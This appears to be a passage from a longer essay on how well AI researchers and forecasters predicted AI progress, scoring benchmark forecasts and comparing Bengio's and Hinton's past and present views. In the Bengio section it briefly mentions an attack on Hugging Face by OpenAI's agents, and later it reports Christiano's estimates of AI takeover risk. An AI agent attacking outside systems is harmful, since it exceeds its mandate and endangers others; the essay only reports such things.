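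| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the program) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters also gave 90% confidence intervals, and the first two results fell outside them. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) told a workshop that MATH scores had risen much faster than the forecasters predicted.

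The small prizes, about $20 per question on average, may have led the forecasters to put in little effort, but a better-paid group also expected slow progress. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score for 2026. The group gave only about a 25% chance that this score would be higher than the one models reached in 2022.

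Timing made the first result look more dramatic. The 50.3% came from Google's Minerva, and Planned Obsolescence points out that the Minerva paper appeared one day before the deadline. The best published score until then was about 7%. If Google had published the paper two days later, the forecasters would have been too optimistic about MATH that year. They would still have been too pessimistic about the next year, because they expected 21% for June 2023 and the score by then was 69.6%.

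AI researchers seem to have expected even less progress on MATH than the forecasters did. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", which introduced the benchmark in 2021, reported that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size, and that on current trends larger models alone would not be enough. At least one person told Steinhardt's group, which built the dataset, that it was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. Steinhardt was astonished that the forecasters expected 52% by 2025, and wasn't sure his own range would have included even 50%. He believes he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. This fits practical bias well, since these researchers had just seen models fail on almost every problem. But these are one research group's own accounts, and none of its members had entered a forecast in the contest.

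Steinhardt did better once he wrote his forecasts down. In July 2022, after Minerva, he published probabilities for June 2023. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, found that the MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result, 86.4%, at his 66th, so his forecast was slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU. The crowd on the public forecasting site Metaculus did a little better, while the Hypermind crowd was again far too low on MMLU. Steinhardt suspects that researchers forecast better when they have to commit to numbers than when they chat with colleagues, but he had also just seen how fast MATH scores could rise.

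Some people had better information than any of these forecasters. One participant said he skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months before it was public.

### Cotra and Piper's review

In a 2023 Planned Obsolescence article, Ajeya Cotra, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, and the journalist Kelsey Piper concluded that language models had surprised machine learning researchers, superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) and almost everyone else in 2022 and 2023. Their best numbers came from Steinhardt's contest, which Open Philanthropy had funded.

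For AI researchers in particular, Planned Obsolescence relies on the 2022 AI Impacts survey and on what academics told Cotra privately. The survey's respondents expected AI to take years to write a high school history essay, or to answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert. Cotra and Piper judged that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months. That is a bad miss by people who work in the field, but it is closer to one surprise than two because the same two models did both tasks.

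### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute put experts and superforecasters in the same contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI, nuclear weapons, biology and climate, and tried to persuade each other over four months. Three years later, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what happened in AI:

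| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat these averages as four yes-or-no forecasts, the experts get a Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% each time. These scores are only partly excused by the fact that all four outcomes had a common cause, better language models. The chance of all four happening can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% on average and the experts at 8.6%. If the experts were calibrated, an outcome they gave an 8.6% chance would happen about once in twelve tries.

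The AI experts were more hopeful than the superforecasters on all four questions. This fits poorly with practical bias, which should have made the experts gloomier than superforecasters who had never trained a model. Todd found the same order when he compared forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. But few AI experts took part in the tournament. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that only five to nine of them answered its questions about when advanced AI would arrive. The term "AI expert" also covers more than people who build models for a living.

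The experts may have been enthusiastic about their own subjects. Experts and superforecasters were both too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Optimism about the technology they knew made the experts' forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The forecasters' optimism about climate technology also makes it hard to argue that they underestimated AI because they are always cautious about technology.

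Discussion didn't always improve the forecasts either. The experts started with much higher estimates for the cost of the most expensive training run of 2030, but both groups ended up predicting between $100 million and $180 million. Cotra expected a run to cost more than $1 billion by 2025. If she was even roughly right, the experts should have kept their original estimates.

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. As individuals, neither beat a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which such formulas predict well.

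### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Everyone who forecast AI after 2023 knew about the earlier surprises and could correct for them. The 421 forecasters in a survey reviewed by Epoch AI already had high expectations, with half expecting high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. About three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less.

Epoch AI also reports that the forecasters' median prediction was almost exactly right on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems (1.1 predicted, 1.13 actual). It was too low on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use (60% against 72.6%), and too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software bugs (88% against 80.9%). Forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

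Faulty tests may explain the overestimate on SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. It found that at least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A perfect programmer would therefore score only about 84% unless they guessed what the faulty tests required, so 88% was hardly a reasonable score to expect.

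A more senior group has done worse. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, so only some of its experts are AI researchers. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating the progress" of the best AI systems.

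The experts underestimated AI progress, but the small test made their error look larger. GPT-5.2 reached its score five years earlier than they expected, but a reader of the article pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had each solved at most one, though together they had solved three different ones. The median forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so it was too low by about three.

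The panel's forecast for another benchmark may also prove too low. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best model at the start of the survey could manage tasks of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was about 18 minutes short of the forecast, with more than seven months of the year left.

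### How well the 2016 survey did

Levermore's full score for the 2016 survey is the best evidence that AI researchers forecast reasonably well, because it covers many researchers and 32 milestones rather than two or three. He judged that 10 of the milestones had happened, and the researchers had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21. They would have scored worse if every date they gave had been 1.5 times as far away (0.27) or 1.5 times as close (0.29). Levermore concluded that they had done a fairly good job.

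The forecasts were modestly successful. Someone who gave every milestone the same 28% chance would also have expected AI to reach nine of them, and would have scored 0.22. The researchers therefore knew roughly how many milestones AI would reach, but gained almost nothing from their opinions about which ones. Those opinions had some value, since assigning the researchers' dates to the milestones at random gives a worse score, 0.27 on average. (Levermore tried this once and got 0.31.) But the researchers were overconfident enough to lose most of that advantage.

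Their mistakes happened to cancel out in the total, because milestones in language arrived early and those in games and robotics arrived late. Levermore's method gives 24 of the milestones a 10% chance, so two or three would be expected to happen, but six did. The six were writing Python, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no known answer, explaining moves in a game, transcribing speech and making a video from a photograph. Of the seven milestones with a 50% chance, three computer games and the laundry didn't happen.

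Some of the late milestones may have been late because companies put little effort into them. The researchers thought AI would almost certainly beat people at Angry Birds within six years. Levermore marked this as not achieved, but no leading company appears to have tried hard to do it. The survey asked what such a company could do if it chose to, but Levermore could only check what companies had done in public, so he probably undercounted the milestones that were feasible.

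Several of Levermore's verdicts were also open to dispute. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) originally gave a score of 0.19, and he raised it to 0.21 after a reader persuaded him to change his verdicts on two milestones. He ruled that AI couldn't yet write a high school essay that would get high marks, although ChatGPT had been out for three months. Reversing that verdict alone would raise the score to 0.24 and move the researchers from clearly better than a coin-tosser to barely better. Another reader doubted that the Python milestone counted, because the question described a system that had only a specification and some examples of sorted lists, while language models had trained on code that contained the answer. Reversing that verdict would return the score to 0.19.

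### Forecasts that came too early

The most famous overestimate by an AI researcher is Hinton's. In 2016 he told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both deadlines have passed and hospitals still hire radiologists. Programs became good at finding particular abnormalities in scans, but a radiologist also decides which scan to do, explains the result to other doctors and takes responsibility for it. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

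His reasoning was close to the optimistic form of practical bias. He had seen neural networks improve extremely fast at recognising images, and he treated radiology as image recognition.

People who worked on self-driving cars made a similar mistake, despite knowing much more about the job. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said in a talk that his eldest son, then 11, could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure he wouldn't need one. The project, by then a company called Waymo, opened its driverless taxis to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. That was only about a year after Urmson's target, but most teenagers still needed a licence. A car that drives well in one sunny suburb must also handle snow, roadworks and other cities before most people can do without one.

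AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks four of five settled predictions as missed. Besides Hinton's, the misses are Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The website picks the loudest public claims, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence of how well ordinary researchers forecast. It also grades a prediction that comes true a month late the same as one that never comes true. Todd considers the size of the delay and judges company leaders less harshly. He thinks that anyone who heard them promise something in six months and expected it in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

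*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within about two years. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, but the group was known more for forecasting than for building models. In early 2026 they graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that speed, two years of the scenario would take about three. The gap overstates their error, because the scenario was one possible course of events and Lifland's own median date for AGI was around 2031. Most of the scenario's descriptions of the world had held up better than its numbers.

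The Metaculus crowd has also moved some of its dates later. Hadshar records that in October 2022 it expected a weak form of general AI in 2028 and a strong form in 2040. Both dates then moved earlier, but between 2025 and 2026 they moved later, and in July 2026 they were August 2028 and October 2032. So after nearly four years of rapid progress, the crowd expected weak general AI at about the same time as it had before ChatGPT. Neither event has happened, so these changes can't be counted as scored errors, but the people who moved their dates later evidently thought their previous forecasts were too early.

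### A company that predicts its own success

In October 2025 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the first goal. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities.

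OpenAI chose the goal, the definition and the measurements, so nobody outside the company has confirmed the result. How much the intern can do on its own is also debatable. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that a person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the intern completed successfully.

The announcement was a plan as well as a forecast. OpenAI could spend more money or move staff if it was falling behind, while nobody at Hypermind could influence a MATH score. The announcement also gave no probability, so it can't be given a Brier score. It is still good evidence about expectations, because OpenAI's leaders thought their research would succeed and risked looking foolish by setting a date less than a year away. So at least by 2025, researchers near the front of the field weren't all discounting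 the prospect of success.

### Where the errors run early and late

Since 2021, benchmark scores have beaten forecasts more often than they have fallen short, at least for language models. But forecasts that machines would take over a whole job have mostly been too early. A benchmark measures what a model can do with clear questions under favorable conditions. To replace a driver or a radiologist, a model also has to handle rare cases, and someone has to be willing to trust it and take responsibility for its mistakes.

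AI has sometimes exceeded forecasts in the real world as well as on tests. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Many forecasters assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew nearly fivefold. The same forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Customers may pay for a program that is useful but often wrong, which is probably why revenue grew faster than expected while AI did not replace radiologists as predicted.

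Forecast errors also depend on how far ahead researchers were predicting. The recent underestimates concern the next few months or years. The only long-range forecasts old enough to score are from the early decades of AI, and most of them predicted progress too soon. Simon's chess prediction took forty years to come true instead of ten, and the median answer to Michie's 1972 poll put human-level AI in 2022. A researcher could therefore underestimate next year's model while overestimating progress over the next fifty years.

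Accuracy on short-term forecasts may not help much in deciding which long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful link between how accurate people were on the short-term questions and how much danger they saw by 2100. The institute's current panel greatly underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, and its median expert still puts AGI in 2050. Moving that date earlier to correct for the error works only if progress on benchmarks brings AGI closer at a steady rate, which many people who expect AGI late deny.

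The long-range forecasts were also inconsistent. Hadshar reports that after the tournament, the median expert gave a 16% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, when the question called this "transformative AI". When asked about the same growth by 2100 without that label, the median expert gave 10%. An event can't be less likely to happen by a later date than by an earlier one, so at least one of those numbers was not a considered forecast.

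## What leading researchers say about their own surprise

Most of what the public knows about the most famous AI researchers' expectations comes from their later statements. Some of them also gave interviews years before ChatGPT, which we can compare with what they remember now. The comparison is more useful for checking what they believed than why they believed it, because an old interview may record an opinion without the real reason for it.

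### Bengio's account

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, shared the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, with Hinton and LeCun. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he described how he had changed his mind about AI. He had started research in 1986, hoping to find a few simple principles behind intelligence. For most of the time since, he didn't think about how people might misuse his results, because the results seemed so far from human abilities. When companies took up deep learning, he began to think about its effects on society, but mostly the good ones.

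Bengio read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which warns that people could lose control of machines more intelligent than they are. Bengio writes that he understood the argument intellectually but had not absorbed what it meant for his own career. He still believed that AI research was good on balance and that existential risk would matter only in the distant future.

He gives several reasons for having set the risk aside. He thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries" away. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He expected society to benefit a great deal from AI long before it became dangerous. Because human-level AI seemed so distant, he also assumed it would work too differently from existing programs for anyone to design safety measures yet.

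When ChatGPT came out, Bengio immediately looked for its failures. He found unusual cases where it wrote incoherent answers, and concluded that it was still a long way from deliberate reasoning, an ability he had spent years trying to add to neural networks. Within a month or two he was more impressed, and decided that the best systems had mostly mastered language, which he calls "completely unexpected".

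GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, though Bengio thought OpenAI had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and training. This was awkward for him because he had argued in his papers that deliberate reasoning would need new ingredients. He had also spent over two years working on a training method that might supply them. If larger models were already narrowing the gap with human reasoning and his method could close the rest, human-level AI might be near. He now estimated, with 90% confidence, that it would take five to 20 years.

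Bengio's remark about incompetent systems describes practical bias about as clearly as we could hope for from a leading researcher. But he says only that their incompetence made it difficult to feel a threat, not that he used it to work out his date. Ana could have a carefully reasoned date for HLMI and still find it hard to fear a program that can't translate a contract.

Bengio's reaction to ChatGPT can also be read in more than one way. It may reflect practical bias, since researchers improve their programs by looking for failures, as Ana does all day. But Bengio also had a theory about which failures mattered, and he found the ones it predicted. He began to change his mind before GPT-4 came out, just from using ChatGPT for longer. So if practical bias shaped his first impression, he overcame it fairly easily, although he had believed for years that human-level AI was decades away.

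### What Bengio said in 2016

Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, interviewed Bengio for MIT Technology Review seven years before the essay. Bengio said that some people were "grossly overestimating the progress" in AI. Researchers fought to make machines slightly more intelligent, he said, "but they are still so stupid". Asked whether AI might start to improve itself and become difficult to control, Bengio answered that this was not how people built AI "these days". He was answering a question about the future by describing current practice, a habit John McCarthy had criticised in John Pierce. Bengio was already reasoning this way in 2016, so he did not invent his practical bias in hindsight.

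He also gave Knight a reason for his doubts that is not in the 2023 essay. Networks at that time learned mainly from examples that people had labelled, such as huge numbers of street photographs with the pedestrians marked. People and animals don't learn this way, and Bengio thought the field was "missing something big". Language models later got round much of this problem by learning from ordinary text, where the next word serves as the label. His doubts in 2016 therefore rested partly on a specific technical gap, and others who knew about it could reasonably have shared them.

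Bengio told Knight that a machine would understand language when it could read a paragraph and answer any question about it reasonably, as a person would. He said the field was "still far from that" but didn't give a number of years. By his later account, the best systems had largely mastered language seven years afterwards. But he can't have thought the whole approach was failing, because his magazine article of the same year, *Machines Who Learn*, appeared under a heading that said AI was finally catching up to its early promise thanks to deep learning.

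The interview fits less well with how he now describes his earlier attitude to danger. In the essay he accuses himself of "looking the other way" from misuse and catastrophic outcomes. But in 2016 he told Knight that people ought to discuss the consequences of AI, and named military uses, manipulative advertising and job losses as his main worries. At about that time, a doctoral student in his laboratory wrote in an online discussion of the interview, *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, that he had talked to Bengio several times about the risks of advanced AI and that Bengio's position had shifted. According to another comment posted there about six years later, GPT-3 had helped to shift researchers' views further. Bengio's opinions had probably been changing gradually for years before ChatGPT.

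### How his explanation has changed

Bengio's later accounts are shorter and put more emphasis on his feelings. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025), he said he had known some of the safety arguments but hadn't taken them seriously until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild. He said love had made him change course. In January 2026, speaking to *Fortune* about the leading AI companies, he described what psychologists call motivated cognition, in which people "don't even allow certain thoughts to arise" if the thoughts threaten their idea of who they are (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). He added that he had experienced the same thing in his own research.

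He had already made this point in the 2023 essay, where he wrote that people want to see themselves as good and will brush aside the idea that their work could be destructive. But the short version doesn't quite fit the record, because the thought that AI might be dangerous did occur to him. He read Russell's draft and discussed the consequences of AI with Knight. He may have meant the narrower thought that his own research might do harm.

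Bengio also can't easily tell which cause mattered most. He remembers reading a book and deciding to carry on as before, but to know why, he would have to know what he would have done if he had been less proud of his work or his programs had been less stupid. In the 2023 essay he says that cognitive biases are most likely still affecting his thinking, which is a good reason not to treat any of his explanations as settled.

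His expected dates have kept moving earlier since 2023. In the 2025 talk he said that the reasoning models of 2024 had broken through barriers he had thought were "still many years into the future", though he had already moved his date much closer by then. In late 2026 he told CBS News in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that he now expected trouble earlier than before because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Reporters tend to ask Bengio for his opinion after dramatic news, so the record may leave out quieter months when his estimate moved later. The repeated shifts in one direction may therefore not mean that he failed to learn from past revisions.

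CBS asked Bengio whether he had achieved his original aim of explaining intelligence and building intelligent machines, and he answered, "Beyond our expectations." He seems to have expected some scientific and practical success, but not this much during his career.

### Hinton's dates

When Hinton left Google in 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he had previously thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even longer. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, November 2015) reported an earlier forecast. In a conversation with Nick Bostrom at the Royal Society in London, Hinton said that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" (passage reproduced in New Savanna, *Horikoshi among us today*, 2015).

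In 2015 that was at least 55 years away, and by 2023 it was at least 47. His memory is therefore fairly accurate, except that 30 years is more optimistic than anything he told Bostrom. Hindsight bias could explain the difference, but he may also have shortened his estimate a little between 2015 and 2023. His 2016 forecast about radiologists was far more optimistic, so he evidently thought reading scans required much less than general intelligence.

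Hinton's memory of his attitude matches the record less well. According to Field, he remembers assuming that superhuman neural networks would be a good thing. But in 2015 he told Bostrom that he was in "the camp that is hopeless". When Bostrom asked if he meant that AI would not be a cause for good, Hinton answered that political systems would use it to terrorise people. He was worried about governments rather than machines escaping control, and Field may have simplified what he said. Still, his answer to Bostrom shows that he had not simply assumed all would be well.

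### Why Hinton changed his mind in 2023

The reason Hinton stressed most in 2023 was that digital systems can share what they learn. If a company trains 1,000 identical copies of a network on different documents, its computers can calculate how each copy's weights should change, average the changes, and apply the result to every copy. Each copy then benefits from all the documents. MIT Sloan illustrates the advantage with a doctor who has seen 100 million patients and would notice trends that a doctor who has seen a thousand would miss.

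People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections, so they have to put what they know into words. Bengio's essay, which credits Hinton with the argument, gives the speed of speech as 39 bits per second. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, come to 2.8 trillion bits, which would take about 2,300 years to transmit at that speed. A data centre link that carries 100 billion bits per second could transmit them in 28 seconds.

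The argument is good, but it is mainly about what happens after machines work on the same principles as human intelligence. If Hinton is right, they would soon go far beyond people, because they could learn from much more experience. This gives him little reason to expect human-level machines in 2035 instead of 2070. It also wasn't news in 2023, because companies had been training networks on many linked processors for years. Hinton probably took the argument more seriously once chatbots were good enough for it to matter. If so, their performance was the real cause of his new date.

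### The reported change of November 2026

In November 2026 several news sites reported that Hinton had shortened his timeline again after hearing three lectures in Toronto by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano helped invent a training technique that made ChatGPT possible, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to Albeu, an Albanian news site, Hinton now thought AI might surpass people much sooner than he had predicted. Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026) reproduces a social media post claiming that Christiano had convinced Hinton it might take as little as 18 months.

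Hinton himself said something weaker. He told the audience that he had been warning people that machines might become smarter than them within 10 years, that Christiano was saying "this stuff might happen in the next 18 months", and that this was terrifying. Știrile ProTV's Romanian report *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” avertizează* took nearly the same quotation from the *Telegraph*, so he very probably said it, but none of these reports quotes him giving a new date of his own. Some of the reports are also careless. Linda Ikeji's Blog's *AI could wipe out humans in the next three years* (2026) says he was preparing for a summit of European leaders on 20 November, although he had spoken to them on 13 November, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026).

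Christiano had not predicted that machines would outsmart people in 18 months either. The figure comes from his second lecture, where he spoke of "material risk" within six to 18 months, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). In the lectures, transcribed in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a "meaningful risk" in the next six to 12 months, and that any number would only express somebody's subjective opinion. Two months earlier, he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He sounded more worried by November, but even a 5% chance of losing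 control would be a material risk.

Dates are also hard to compare when the speaker says only that something "might" happen. If Hinton gave superhuman AI a 5% chance of arriving within 18 months, 40% within 10 years and 75% within 20, he could truthfully say that it might arrive within any of these periods. In the spring of 2026 he was saying that it could come within 20 years, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, and by the autumn he was saying 10. He may not have changed his mind between the two. The only large revision he has clearly described as his own is the one from 2023.

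He doesn't claim to know the date very well. In August 2026 he said that "nobody really has a clue" what AI will be like in 10 years (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*). He added that 10 years earlier few people would have expected chatbots that can answer almost any question and occasionally make things up. Bengio's 2016 interview is an example of this.

### Researchers with other stories

LeCun saw the same chatbots and still maintains that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. In May 2026 he suggested that current models are not intelligent at all, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026). He defined intelligence as the ability to solve new problems without prior training, which excludes knowledge and learned skills. He was also cautious about timing ten years earlier. The online discussion of Bengio's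 2016 interview described him and Bengio as believing that advanced AI was far from imminent, while approving of people who thought about its risks.

LeCun's case makes it harder to explain Bengio's earlier views by his daily work alone. Both spent decades improving neural networks that didn't work very well, and they started from similar opinions. After ChatGPT, Bengio moved his estimate for human-level AI decades earlier, while LeCun kept his doubts. They may have weighed the same experience differently, or LeCun may have a firmer theory about what language models lack.

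LeCun has been consistent, but he could still be wrong. GPT-6 Astra's score on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against his view. He could reply that the model didn't meet his condition because it had an enormous amount of training, perhaps on similar puzzles. But every language model is trained heavily, so it's hard to say what result would change his mind.

Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's work on its Gemini models, said in the same week that, by contrast, he would probably have called today's models AGI if somebody had shown them to him seven years earlier. He doesn't call them that now, because they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. Researchers who keep raising their standard for AGI as the models improve may never feel surprised by its arrival, even if the same models would have amazed them years earlier.

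Russell's account is easier to check because he published his concerns in advance, when he didn't think general-purpose AI was close. Bengio had much the same timeline but treated it as a reason to leave the problem for later, while Russell thought researchers should start on it.

The researcher from symbolic AI who commented on the Understanding AI article was surprised for a different reason. He wrote that the deep learning boom "caught ME by surprise", and he pointed out his own contempt in calling neural networks "subsymbolic". He commented anonymously, so nobody can look up what he said in the 1990s, but the admission is believable because it doesn't flatter him. His contempt suggests that he had dismissed neural networks without knowing them well. Bengio and Hinton, by contrast, believed in the method and knew its failures well.

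### How far to trust these accounts

Bengio and Hinton seem to remember being less worried about AI than they were, which is the opposite of what we would expect from hindsight bias. Their old interviews support what they now say about how distant human-level AI seemed, but both had been more worried about its misuse than their later accounts suggest. They may remember it this way because suddenly seeing the danger makes a simpler story than worrying about it for years and carrying on with the work.

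Journalists also like the simpler story. In May 2023 a BBC headline said that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. He writes that he never said this, and told the BBC only that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their careers and identities around AI. Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* calls Hinton "something of a doomsaying celebrity" and lists his appearances on CNN, PBS, CBC, the BBC and *60 Minutes*. In WNYC Studios' radio interview *Geoffrey Hinton: “It’s Far Too Late” to Stop Artificial Intelligence*, the host called the rise of ChatGPT "a future that nobody expected", although Hinton had told VentureBeat a year earlier that he had always known deep learning would succeed.

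The press portrayed Bengio differently before 2023. Malik (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, recommended his interview with Knight for bringing "much needed sanity" to a debate that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had inflamed. In January 2026 Bengio was in the news for becoming more optimistic "by a big margin", and by the end of the year for warning about huge dangers. These views are compatible, because he thinks he has found a way to build AI without hidden goals but fears that companies will build something dangerous before his method is ready. Anyone who read only the headlines would think he had changed his mind twice in three years.

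Researchers can also have personal reasons to remember being surprised. Newsbomb's *Ο «νονός της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης» αποκαλύπτει ότι φοβάται αυτό που δημιούργησε*, a Greek report of a BBC interview from January 2026, describes Hinton as very sad about how dangerous AI has become. But he said he wouldn't undo his work, because others would have developed AI without him and he would make the same decisions again with the same knowledge, a defence that is stronger the less he knew at the time. Bengio is more critical of himself and told CBS that he should have seen the most serious risks earlier. This is harder to admit, though it probably also makes his warnings more persuasive.

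These researchers are few, and they influence each other. Bengio took part of his argument about superhuman machines from Hinton and some of his awareness of the risk from Russell, and Christiano frightened Hinton. If all four sound alarmed, their judgements are not independent. Hinton told Zhao (2025) that the media's habit of crediting one person is almost always misleading in science, and that AI would have arrived only a week or two later without him.

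They are not typical of the field either. Bengio was 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in five to 20 years, between 2028 and 2043. If he split the remaining 10% evenly between earlier and later dates, he thought it was 95% likely by 2043. Two months later, the researchers in the AI Impacts survey, taken together, gave HLMI less than a 50% chance of arriving by then.

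## Explanations for the surprise, and how well each fits

Researchers can report that something surprised them more reliably than they can say why, so it is safer to check what each proposed explanation predicts against surveys, forecasts and old documents. Lists of psychological biases don't help much. Davies and Roy-Stang (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, note that the literature contains more than 200 biases, which is enough to match almost any mistake after the fact. The availability heuristic, the habit of judging by whatever comes to mind most easily, could make a researcher too pessimistic about AI because she remembers her program's failures, or too optimistic because she has just read a headline about AI detecting diseases. Davies and Roy-Stang propose experiments to test whether such biases affect people's views of AI, but they didn't run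 them.

### Yudkowsky's case for practical bias

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent writer on the risks of advanced AI, made the fullest argument for practical bias five years before ChatGPT. *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) lists the reasons that heads of AI laboratories gave in popular articles for thinking AGI was decades away. They said that they didn't know how to build it with present technology, that their work was much harder than the public realised, and that they spent enough time with AI systems to know how stupid the systems still were. Bengio later gave this last reason for not feeling threatened.

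Yudkowsky thought the difficulty of the work was a poor guide to when advances would come, because tools improve. He asked people on Twitter how many years back they would have to go for one computer science graduate with today's tools to be able to reproduce, in a week, anything the whole field could do with neural networks at the time. The most common answer was five. He didn't know how qualified the respondents were, but five years sounded right to him. Researchers never feel the work getting easier, however, because nobody pays them to do what a graduate can do in a week, so they move on to whatever is still hard with the new tools.

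Bayes' rule shows why her sense of difficulty shouldn't change her mind. Suppose Ana gives HLMI a 30% chance of arriving within ten years, and expects to have a hard week at work 99% of the time whether it is near or far. After a hard week, her estimate should be

(0.3 × 0.99) / (0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.99) = 30%,

which is where she started. If she lowers it a little after every hard week, she is showing practical bias. She would learn more from something that differs between the two cases, such as how quickly last year's hard tasks have become easy.

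This argument works against a general feeling of difficulty, but not against every doubt that comes from daily work. In 2016 Bengio could name a specific obstacle, that networks needed examples labelled by people. Such an obstacle is more likely to exist if human-level AI is far away, so he was reasonable to count it as evidence.

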